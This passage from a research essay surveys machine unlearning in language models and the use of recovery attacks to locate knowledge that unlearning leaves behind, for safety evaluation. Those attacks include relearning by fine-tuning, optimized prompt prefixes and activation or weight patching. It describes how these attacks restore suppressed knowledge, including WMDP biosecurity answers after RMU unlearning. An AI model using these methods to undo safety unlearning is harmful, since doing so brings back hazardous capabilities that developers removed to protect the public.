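# Using Capability Recovery Attacks to Locate Knowledge That Unlearning Leaves Behind

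## What unlearning leaves behind and what it means to locate it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. For language models, the demand comes from privacy law, copyright disputes, and the worry that a model could help someone build a weapon. Retraining a large model without the unwanted text is far too expensive to repeat for every request, so researchers look for cheaper ways to edit the existing weights. Many of these edits turn out to be shallow. A *recovery attack* is any procedure that makes an unlearned model show the forgotten knowledge again. Even mild attacks can work, such as fine-tuning the model a little more, storing its weights at lower precision, pushing its internal activations in some direction, or rewording the prompt. People mostly use these attacks to show that unlearning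 methods fail, but the way an attack brings back a fact may also show where the fact remains or what was suppressing it. A developer could then use that information to remove the fact.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on twenty questions and answers about an invented novelist, Aino Varjola, and the model learns to answer "Turku" when asked where she was born. The developer then runs an unlearning method on the twenty pairs, and the model names other towns or produces nonsense instead. Later, somebody fine-tunes it for a few steps on harmless facts about Varjola, such as her genre and her parents' jobs, that never mention Turku, and the model answers "Turku" again. Real experiments have had similar results. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a small model forget that a fictitious author had written "Le Petit Sultan". The model gave the title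 as "Tensor Law" until fine-tuning on questions about another of his books restored the right answer. Some information about the book had apparently stayed in the weights. Information that stays in the weights after unlearning is *residual knowledge*, whether or not the model ever outputs it.

### What counts as forgetting

The *forget set* is the data whose knowledge unlearning should remove, here the twenty pairs about Varjola, and the *retain set* is the data whose knowledge it should preserve. Unlearning turns the *original* model into the *unlearned* model. The standard for comparison is a *retain-only* model, which has had the same training without the forget set.

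Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning by comparison with models trained on the retain set alone. Because training involves randomness, they compare probability distributions over models. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as the retain-only models. It is approximate if a chosen distance between the two distributions, based on either weights or behaviour, stays within a tolerance τ.

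Unlearning should therefore leave a model that answers as a retain-only model would, rather than one that stays silent. A retain-only model has read nothing about Varjola, but it will sometimes guess Turku because the name looks Finnish. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the size of this effect. It scored answers about fictitious authors with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it had seen any of the authors and 0.98 after fine-tuning on them. A model that refuses every question and scores near zero has overshot. Outside a benchmark, though, nobody has a retain-only model to compare with. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) calls it a counterfactual, and obtaining it would require the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

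By this standard, much of what the literature calls unlearning is not unlearning, such as training a model to refuse or lowering its score on questions about pathogens. Yoon and colleagues want other names for these practices, but usage has not changed. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a review of what unlearning can and cannot do for safety, uses the word for any change after which a system neither exhibits nor retains what a forget corpus demonstrates.

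A model that has stopped answering "Turku" may no longer hold the fact (*erasure*), or it may still hold it but be kept from producing it (*suppression*). Jang and Lee argue in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) that scores computed from outputs cannot distinguish the two. Barez and colleagues think that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave the neural patterns behind it largely untouched, and Hu's group reached a similar conclusion from its relearning experiments. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places weakened but surviving representations between erasure and suppression, and reserves the term "true forgetting" for models that withstand every class of attacker, including one who has the weights.

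That last criterion cannot be tested in full, because nobody can run every attack. One successful attack establishes that the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased, provided the attack did not itself supply the answer. If every attack tried fails, the knowledge may still be present, because strong enough suppression looks the same from the outside as erasure.

### How the edits work, and how people score them

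Most of the methods at issue fine-tune the original model on a special loss. They differ in what the loss pushes on.

*Gradient ascent* runs training backwards and makes the forget-set answers less likely. *Gradient difference* does the same while it continues ordinary training on the retain set. Plain ascent tends to wreck the model, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why: the push against an answer does not weaken once the model has stopped giving it, so the weights keep drifting. Their own method, NPO, treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response with no preferred response beside it. Write p for the probability that the current model gives the answer and p₀ for the original model's probability. The loss on one answer is then

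(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ),

where β is a setting that controls how quickly the push fades as p falls below p₀. As β goes to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that measuring progress against p₀ wastes effort on answers the original model barely knew. Their variant, SimNPO, drops p₀ and corrects for the length of the answer.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on *activations*, the numbers a model computes between its layers. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) push the activations on forget-set text at one chosen layer toward a fixed random vector, scaled up so that later layers can make little use of it. A second loss term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to their original values. Only the weights of that layer and the two below it change, so an investigator can check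 whether a probe locates the edit correctly.

ELM (erasure of language memory), described in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), compares the model's own predictions after a prefix such as "as a novice" with those after "as an expert". It then trains the model to favour words that are more likely after the novice prefix. The changes go into small add-on matrices in the early layers.

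None of these losses includes a term for where the fact is stored. RMU and ELM confine the edit to certain layers, but any change to those layers that lowers the loss satisfies the objective. In the Varjola case, gradient ascent can succeed equally well by erasing the stored link between her and Turku or by training a late layer to lower the probability of "Turku" whenever her name appears.

Researchers score the results on a few shared benchmarks, including TOFU, on which the Varjola example is based. GPT-4 wrote twenty question-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors from attributes fixed in advance, such as birthplace, and the forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the experimenters know exactly where the model's information about them came from, and it is practical to train a retain-only model. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute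 a *truth ratio*, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one. They then test whether the unlearned and retain-only models have the same distribution of ratios, and call the p-value the *forget quality*. None of the four methods they tried raised it above 0.05, even on the smallest forget set, so the test could still distinguish every unlearned model from one that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

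MUSE covers news articles and books. Fan and colleagues describe it as testing for verbatim passages, the facts in them, and signs that the model trained on the text. For WMDP, Li and colleagues collected 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy falls to near the 25 percent expected from random guessing. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and its score on MMLU, a general exam, by one point. WMDP has no precise forget set or retain-only model, so Yoon and colleagues count its score as a measure of capability suppression.

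The evidence for RMU also shows that a failed probe can mislead. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on the unlearned models. The probes' accuracy on the forgotten questions was only slightly above chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information. However, the 2025 review cites later work that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that the model injects when it detects a hazardous context. The review also lists weakness under adversarial fine-tuning as the limitation of this family of methods. A failed linear probe rules out only knowledge stored in a linearly readable format, and a random vector of large norm is a good way to disrupt that format in particular.

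### The parts of a transformer that the probes touch

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector passes up through the layers. Each layer adds something to it and leaves the earlier contents in the sum, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. If hₗ is the vector after layer l, then

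hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ,

where aₗ comes from the layer's attention and mₗ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It is how anything the model has gathered at the tokens "Aino Varjola" can reach the end of the question, where the model has to produce the next word.

The MLP works on one position at a time and can be seen as a kind of memory with many units. Unit i has a *key*, kᵢ, and a fixed *value vector*, vᵢ. How strongly the key matches the incoming vector x determines a *coefficient*, cᵢ = f(kᵢ · x), and the unit adds cᵢvᵢ to the stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these terms over all units. (Many recent models compute the coefficient with an extra gate but otherwise work the same way.) Keys and value vectors are weights, so they stay the same for every prompt, while coefficients depend on the prompt. An edit can therefore leave a value vector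 intact but remove nearly all of its effect by shifting the key so that the coefficient stays near zero. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token that could come next.

### Storage, readout and block

The question "where is the fact?" covers three separate things. *Storage* is where the model holds the link between Varjola and Turku, for instance in MLP value vectors that activate on her name. *Readout* is the path from there to the output, which includes the attention that carries the information to the end of the question and the later layers that turn it into the word "Turku". The *block* is whatever unlearning changed to stop the stored link from reaching the output. It might be a shifted key, an attention head that no longer attends to the name, or a late MLP that adds a vector pointing away from "Turku". If unlearning overwrote the stored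 link, there is no block to find, and no attack should recover "Turku" more often than a retain-only model would guess it.

A recovery attack can succeed through any of these. The few steps of fine-tuning that restored "Turku" may have undone the block and left storage alone, in which case comparing the weights before and after will point to the block. They may instead have built a new path around it. The difference matters to someone who wants to edit the model, because only an edit to storage would erase the fact. Strengthening a block suppresses the fact further, and cutting one readout path leaves it available to any question that reaches it by another path, such as one about writers from Turku.

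The commonest mistake is to read a layer number as an address. Take an unlearned model with 32 layers. An investigator runs the original and the unlearned model on the birthplace question, copies the original's residual stream after layer 20, at the last token of the question, into the unlearned model, and lets the remaining layers run. (This is *activation patching*.) "Turku" comes back. It is tempting to say that layer 20 stores the fact. But the stream is a running total:

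h₂₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₂₀ + m₂₀).

A successful patch doesn't show that the patched layer stores the fact, because the copied vector contains everything the first twenty layers have written. The MLP in layer 6 may have supplied "Turku" at the tokens of Varjola's name, and attention in layer 17 may have carried it to the patched position. The patch would work just as well at layer 25. At layer 32, the last layer, it has to work unless unlearning changed the output step, because the investigator is pasting in the original model's finished answer.

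The experiment shows that layers 21 to 32 of the unlearned model can still turn a good state into "Turku", so the damage that matters for this question happens at or below layer 20. This puts an upper bound on where the block is, but doesn't show where the fact is stored. The same patch might fail at layer 12 for two reasons. Either the fact had not yet reached the last token, so there was nothing to copy, or it had arrived and something in layers 13 to 20 of the unlearned model removed it. These cases call for quite different edits, but the failed patch is consistent with both.

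Measurements on real models follow the pattern expected of a running total. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patched in the opposite direction, from a retain-only model into the original, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. The results below are for one TOFU question, whose answer is "historical fiction", on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

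| Patched layer | Fall in log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| 5 and below | under the 0.05 noise threshold |
| 7 | 0.053 |
| 9 | 0.346 |
| 11 | 0.838 |
| 13 | 1.299 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 |

If these results showed where the fact is stored, they would put it in the last layer, whereas earlier research cited by Gandikota and colleagues places factual knowledge in early to middle layers. The two don't conflict, because the patch covers only the positions from which the model predicts the answer, so the numbers measure how much of the fact has reached those positions by each layer. Even the differences between consecutive rows, which are similar in size from layer 9 on, would at best show where the information arrives.

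### Attacks as measurements

The proposal is to treat each recovery attack as a measurement. An investigator unlearns a fact, attacks the model until the fact returns, and uses what the attack changed to work out where the storage, the readout or the block lies. The investigator then edits that location and attacks the model again. The new attacks should include kinds that weren't used to choose the edit, since a model can easily learn to withstand one particular test.

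Successful attacks offer some hope because they may reveal something about where knowledge is stored, which the usual losses do not. Location seems to matter, since Gandikota and colleagues found that adapters on early layers changed the model's knowledge most precisely while preserving its broader abilities. However, an investigator could find the right place and still fail to remove a fact permanently if the model holds a second copy elsewhere, or if an edit strong enough to destroy the fact also destroys neighbouring facts.

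Barez and colleagues give reason to expect the approach to work better on some knowledge than on other knowledge. They say the main limitation of model editing is the difficulty of locating the relevant representations. In their account, the influence of identifiable training examples is the easiest case, general knowledge scattered over many documents is harder, and capabilities that arise when a model combines several skills are hardest. Varjola's birthplace is an easy case because it has one known source and one short answer. A WMDP question may be close to the hardest case, where they warn that a model can rebuild what it lost from benign knowledge that unlearning did not target. A probe can't locate leftover storage for an answer recovered this way, because there is none.

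## Showing that the attack found the knowledge and did not supply it

A recovery attack can locate knowledge that unlearning left behind only if the attack didn't supply that knowledge itself. Suppose a few steps of fine-tuning make a model answer "Turku" again, but the training sentences included one about Varjola growing up in Finland's oldest city. The model could have inferred the town from that sentence and its general knowledge. If it did, the changed weights would show where fine-tuning wrote a new fact, and editing them would only undo the attack.

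Prompts and activations can contain answers too. A question that offers four towns narrows the choice, and optimizing a long prompt until the model answers correctly may write the answers into the prompt. An investigator who copies activations from the original model may be copying the answer, as in the earlier patching example. With fine-tuning, the obvious precaution is to leave the answers out of the training text, as *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that includes relearning attacks, does. The text can still imply an answer, and regularities in a dataset can make its answers easier to guess.

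### Testing on facts the attacker never had

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test around this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the original model had learned that year. If unlearning really removes the date, it should leave the same weights in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

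I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Choose facts that do not imply one another, so that somebody who knew all but one still couldn't guess the last. One of their datasets consists of major events of the twentieth century and the years in which they happened.
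2. Unlearn all of them, with a limit on the damage to other abilities. In the main results, accuracy on the retain set falls by at most 5 percent of its original value.
3. Split the facts at random into five groups of 157. The attacker gets four groups (T), and the fifth (V) stays hidden.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T. Deeb and Roger unlearned from plain sentences but fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.
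5. Test the result on V, and compare it with the original model after the same fine-tuning.

Unlearning acted on both T and V, so if it installed a general block, fine-tuning on T may also lift the block from V. Fine-tuning on T can't teach the model anything about V. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning.

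For knowledge that Llama 3 8B had acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers) on the dates, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. On the dates, even RMU strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25 percent did not prevent the recovery.

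The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 80 percent on four-way questions, an unlearned model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of about 31 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean that the attack restored about 83 percent of the original model's margin over chance, which is still most of it.

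Knowledge added by fine-tuning was harder to recover after some unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was under 35 percent for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, not far above guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about fictitious authors, make erasure look easier than it is for pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of this kind, though.

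To check whether the birthdays were independent of each other, Deeb and Roger took a model that had not been trained on any of them and fine-tuned it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2 percent, six points above chance. That excess is slightly larger than their error margin of about 5.5 points, and some of it may come from reporting the best of several learning rates and epochs. The same check was not possible for the dates, because every Llama 3 model was trained on text about the twentieth century, so their independence is a matter of judgement.

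In another experiment, they built a model in which they knew where the birthdays were stored and where the block was. They trained the birthdays into the lower half of the layers, with the upper half frozen, until accuracy reached 98 percent. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the upper half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the forgotten birthdays and 82 percent on the others. Fine-tuning on T quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back up to 83 percent. The attack can therefore remove a block that covers only some people's birthdays, at least when the experimenters have made the block themselves.

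A low score after the attack is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss facts that are each hidden in a separate place in the model, because unblocking the facts in T would not unblock those in V. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, where training on any set of examples teaches the model something about the rest.

Later unlearning methods do better on tests of this kind. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports lower accuracy on the hidden facts, for both dates and WMDP questions, after adding a technique called MCU. It compares checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy before the attack, because rises from different starting points, such as 30 and 45 percent, are hard to compare. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gave the attacker part of the forget set and found that the attack recovered little beyond that part. High recovery therefore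 depends on the unlearning method, and the test can distinguish between methods.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied which training data restore unlearned knowledge. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors, then asked for those authors' full names. Fine-tuning on name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names. Fine-tuning on different questions about the forgotten authors worked less well, even though this text contained their names, and it restored none of them when the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent. Recovery therefore doesn't require the answer to be in the training data, and including the answer doesn't guarantee recovery. The name questions seem to work because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is ..."), which fine-tuning on other authors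 restored. This fits Deeb and Roger's design, in which T and V share a format.

### The case that evaluations are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that the usual attacks often can't establish whether unlearning failed. For their most direct evidence, which involves no unlearning, they rewrote TOFU as 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, though TOFU's invented authors are unrelated to one another. Feng and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains spurious correlations that help a model guess. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at answering with a letter. An unlearned model's score would rise for the same reasons, and a careless investigator would count the rise as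 recovered knowledge.

They make a similar argument about optimized prompts. Earlier researchers had used an attack called Enhanced GCG to find a string of 100 tokens that, placed before any WMDP biology question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 percent. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold roughly

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Specifying the right option for 55 percent of about 1,300 four-way questions takes

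1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

So the string has room for all the answers the model got right, and it needs even less room than this because guessing gets a quarter of them. But that doesn't mean it contains them. The optimization used fewer than ten questions, and it isn't obvious where the answers to the rest would have come from.

Feng and colleagues try to show that a prompt can inject knowledge into a model. They overfitted a small Llama model to the WMDP biology test, optimized a prefix on that model with seven questions, and gave the prefix to the ordinary Llama, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They take this as a sign of injection, but the prefix may instead have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew. Overfitting to shuffled answers would have helped separate the two explanations. Their argument only requires that a gain from an optimized prompt be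 ambiguous, and I think the experiment establishes that.

The results also depend on whether answers are scored by the letter to which the model gives the highest probability or by the text of the answer. With the optimized prefix, the unlearned model scored 53.9 percent by letter but 26.3 percent, about chance on the four-way version, when it had to generate the answer. Fine-tuning attacks also restored accuracy by letter more than accuracy by text, especially after NPO. They needed fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. However, multiple-choice scoring can also hide remaining knowledge. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, reviewed twelve methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often makes unlearning look more successful than the model's free-form answers do.

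Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will actually use the model. They therefore want researchers to state an "injection budget", such as the number of bits in a prompt, and to report leakage in several answer formats. They also recommend tests of memorization as a demanding standard. One such test divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A high ratio is good evidence that the text is in the model, but a low ratio is inconclusive.

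### Which recovery results survive

Deeb and Roger's results on pretrained facts largely hold up, because the attacker's data contain nothing about the hidden facts. The format objection still applies, since they used multiple-choice questions, but it limits what one can conclude about the model's ability to use the facts. A model that picks the right years far more often than chance must have some information about them, even if it could not write them unprompted.

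Feng and colleagues themselves cite another result that is hard to explain unless the model kept the knowledge. Fine-tuning an RMU model on five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, close to the original model's 64.4 percent. Five samples can't contain the answers to about 1,300 questions. The exact names that Yoon, Hong and colleagues recovered are also hard to attribute to guessing, as is "Le Petit Sultan", the book title from the earlier relearning work.

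For TOFU, the best answer to the objection is to attack a model that never had the knowledge. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They measured general utility and extraction strength, a score for how readily a model reproduces the forgotten answers. The table gives both before and after fine-tuning on retain-set data alone.

| Model | Extraction strength, before → after | Utility, before → after |
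|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.064 → 0.063 | 0.596 → 0.597 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 → 0.284 | 0.199 → 0.598 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.215 | 0.487 → 0.603 |
| RMU | 0.105 → 0.412 | 0.561 → 0.602 |

The retain-only model's score rose by only 0.017 even when the attack data came from the forget set itself, compared with 0.315 for RMU. The regularities that Feng and colleagues found in their multiple-choice version can't explain the recovery with these attacks and this scoring method.

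Claims based on the speed of relearning are weaker. Researchers often treat fast relearning as a sign of residual knowledge and slow relearning as a sign of erasure, but Deeb and Roger point out that this approach lacks a reliable baseline. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) shows that networks can be slow to relearn something they still represent. In networks fine-tuned to stop using certain grammar rules, more fine-tuning made the rules slower to relearn, and this slowdown began while a linear probe could still read the rules from the activations almost perfectly.

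### Estimating residual knowledge without an attack

An audit that never attacks the model can't feed it answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same texts. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let B and U be the activations of the original (base) and unlearned models. Each model's information about Y splits into a part that only it has and a part that both share:

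I(Y; B) = (only in B) + R

I(Y; U) = (only in U) + R

The shared part, R, is their measure of residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train one simple classifier on B and another on U to predict Y, and penalize the pair for disagreeing. Classifiers that must agree can only use information that both models contain. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the activations, then

R = H(Y) − (average prediction loss of the two classifiers),

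with the loss as low as the agreement constraint allows. On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, R was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002, which is a good sign that the classifiers weren't just recognizing the subject matter of the texts.

Goel and colleagues then attacked the models. Across three model families, R had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks and 0.45 to 0.56 with the success of attacks that remove a direction from the activations. For a standard test of whether a text was in a model's training data, the correlations were 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44. R had the higher correlation in every case, but a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation in attack success. The figures also pool different unlearning methods, datasets and model sizes.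 The correlations could arise because crude methods leave more traces and are also easier to reverse. If so, R would be of little use to an auditor comparing two models unlearned in the same way.

RMU raises a more serious doubt. The next table compares the audit's results on a small Llama model with the average rise in extraction strength that Chen and colleagues measured across three fine-tuning attacks. Both used TOFU and models of about a billion parameters, but the unlearning runs were separate.

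| Method | Residual knowledge R, in bits (Goel and colleagues) | Average rise under attack (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.193 |
| Gradient difference | 0.24 | 0.198 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.420 |

The method with the least residual knowledge by the audit's measure recovered the most. This is probably because the classifiers, like the linear probes in the original work on RMU, can't decode what RMU has scrambled, and they use only the final layer. Goel and colleagues say that their estimate is a lower bound, so a high R is a good reason to reject an unlearned model. They also suggest that an R near zero could certify unlearning, but the RMU results count against that.

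R also doesn't directly measure what most people want to know, which is whether the model still holds the answers. Y is membership in the forget set, and a model might carry traces of having trained on the Varjola questions without retaining "Turku". R also doesn't locate anything yet, since the authors leave a layer-by-layer version to future work.

### Controls for a recovery experiment

The controls below apply to any of the probes, and an investigator should run them before interpreting a location.

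- Run the same attack on a retain-only model, with the same data, number of steps and rule for choosing the best result. The evidence for residual knowledge is the unlearned model's score after the attack minus the retain-only model's score after the attack. The unlearned model's own rise can mislead, because a model that refuses everything starts below the level of one that never saw the facts. For patching, the equivalent is to paste the activations into a model that never learned the facts. One retain-only model may be unrepresentative, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers with different random seeds to see how much they varied. When the pretraining data are unavailable, an investigator can do what *FIT to Forget* (2026) did: write synthetic facts, check that the model doesn't know them, and fine-tune one copy on all of them and another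 on the retain set only.

- Hold back independent facts. The attack may use some of the forgotten facts, but the score should come from others that they don't imply. Free-text answers such as names are better than letters, and reporting both guards against the format effects that Feng and colleagues found.

- Apply random perturbations of equal size. Measure how far the attack moved the weights or activations in each layer, and move them equally far in several random directions. If "Turku" comes back just as often, the block is fragile and the attack's particular direction is no guide to where it lies. For fine-tuning, irrelevant text is a useful companion test, provided it gets the same number of updates. The results vary: *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that unrelated Wikipedia text failed to restore WMDP knowledge in models unlearned by misdirecting their activations, whereas Yoon, Hong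 and colleagues found that "Lorem ipsum" filler restored forgotten Harry Potter answers about as well as relevant text.

- Check general ability before and after the attack. In the results from Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning tripled the utility of the gradient-ascent model, so some of its recovered answers may simply reflect a broken model working again. RMU's utility hardly changed, which makes its recovery easier to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a gradient-ascent version of Zephyr-7B in which relearning partly repaired a collapsed model and did not restore the targeted knowledge. Changes to the weights in such a case may show where the general damage was, and an investigator could easily mistake that for the location of the forgotten fact.

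## Patching activations and restoring weights

Fine-tuning can bring back "Turku" by changing any weight in the model, and the investigator then has to work out which changes mattered. With patching, the investigator first chooses a location in the unlearned model, copies in the original model's activations or weights at that location, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the answer returns. Patching therefore gives the most direct evidence of where the knowledge is. It requires the full weights of both models, which a developer checking its own work will usually have.

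### Running a layer sweep

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the method for one model that reads two prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". For unlearning, the prompt stays the same and the models differ. A sweep on the Varjola question goes like this:

1. Record the log-probability that the original and the unlearned model each give to "Turku".
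2. Decide what to copy. The residual stream after a layer is the coarsest choice, and the output of a single attention head or MLP is finer. Decide also at which token positions to copy it.
3. Run the original model on the question and save those activations.
4. Run the unlearned model on the same question, overwrite its activations at one layer with the saved ones, and let the later layers run.
5. Compute the share of the gap that the patch closes: (patched − unlearned) / (original − unlearned), all in log-probabilities.
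6. Repeat for every layer and for many questions.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, moving on to single components, and only then testing the connections between them. (Causal tracing, the best-known sweep for factual knowledge, uses one model and a prompt blurred with noise, and researchers dispute whether the layers it picks are the right ones to edit.)

The sweep can also run the other way. Copying from the original model into the unlearned one tests what is enough to remove the forgetting, while copying in the reverse direction tests what is enough to install it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not equivalent, so they may not identify the same layers. They explain the difference with logic gates. If unlearning changed two layers, suppressing the answer may require both changes (an AND gate), or either one may be enough (an OR gate).

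| How the two changes combine | Put one original layer into the unlearned model | Put one unlearned layer into the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed to suppress "Turku" | "Turku" returns | "Turku" stays |
| Either is enough to suppress "Turku" | "Turku" stays hidden | "Turku" disappears |

An investigator who tested single layers in only one direction would find both changed layers or neither, depending on how the changes combine. In real models, some components also take over when others fail, so a patch that damages one route to a fact can make that route look much less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

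The effect of a patch also depends on which token positions are copied. If the investigator copies the residual stream at every position, it replaces everything the recipient's lower layers computed. The patched model then consists of the donor's layers up to that point and the recipient's layers above it, so patching activations is equivalent to restoring the weights of the lower layers. If the investigator copies only the last position, later attention layers can still use the recipient's own activations at earlier positions.

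### Putting back coefficients, value vectors and attention

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported an early study of this kind on unlearned language models in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. To find which part of the computation unlearning had changed in LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, they restored the original model's MLP coefficients (cᵢ), value vectors (vᵢ) or attention states in windows of five adjacent layers.

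They measured the result with a *Knowledge Recovery Score*. Let L be the mean squared error between a model's output scores and those of the original model on the same text. Then

KRS = 1 − L(restored) / L(unlearned).

If the unlearned model's error is 4.0 and a restoration brings it down to 0.4, the score is 0.9. A restoration that changes nothing scores 0, and one that moves the model further from the original gets a negative score.

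Restoring the value vectors gave scores under 0.001. Restoring coefficients and attention together gave scores that peaked above 0.9. To see why this suggests a change in readout, mark the unlearned model's quantities with a prime and compare what the MLPs in the window compute:

- unlearned model: Σ c′ᵢv′ᵢ
- with the original value vectors: Σ c′ᵢvᵢ
- with the original coefficients: Σ cᵢv′ᵢ

Restoring the original value vectors made almost no difference, but restoring the original coefficients along with attention brought the output most of the way back, even though the model was still using its unlearned value vectors. If the model stores its facts in the value vectors, unlearning seems to have left those facts in place and changed how strongly the model draws on them. Lee and colleagues also summarize the study this way, and place the changed coefficients in the final layers.

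The near-zero score for value vectors would be weak evidence by itself. If unlearning had both damaged a value vector and pushed its coefficient to zero, restoring only the vector would have no effect, because it would still be multiplied by zero. This is the case in the lower row of the table above, where a second change keeps the answer hidden. The high score for coefficients and attention makes the damaged-store explanation unlikely, since the model got close to the original's output without the original value vectors. However, the restored attention states may have carried some of the answer past the MLPs.

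These results are much weaker evidence of where the block is. A coefficient is cᵢ = f(kᵢ · x), so it can fall because unlearning moved the key kᵢ in that layer or because the incoming vector x changed, and x depends on every layer below. Restoring a coefficient in layer 28 undoes the effects of both changes. The score also covers the model's entire output, not just the forgotten answer, so a restoration could score well by bringing back the original model's phrasing.

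### Activations and weights can point to different places

Coefficients are activations and value vectors are weights, so comparing them needs some care. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the difference directly, though for instruction following rather than unlearning. The researchers swapped one attention head or MLP unit at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, using activations in one set of experiments and weights in another. They measured how far each swap restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction.

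For the instruction to answer in capital letters, the most important activations were mostly in attention heads in the middle layers, but the most important weights were in MLP units in the early layers. The two lists overlapped little. When Sun and colleagues disabled a few of the top heads from the activation list, the behaviour broke down, but putting only those heads into the base model recovered little of it. The heads seem to collect and pass on a signal that other components create. The MLP units from the weight list recreated the behaviour much better. Sun and colleagues also traced the inputs to the top heads and found many of the same early units.

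An unlearned model and its original also share an architecture, so this kind of swap would suit them. It would help with the ambiguity in the coefficients, because restoring only the weights that make up kᵢ leaves x unchanged. However, testing every MLP unit took about 25 hours in a 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days in a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient-based approximation took less than half a minute for each, but its list of the top 1,000 units matched 80 percent of the exact list for the smaller model and only 49 percent for the larger one.

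### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues turned patching into a score for comparing unlearning methods. They copy activations into the original model, only at the positions from which it predicts the answer. The measurement has two stages.

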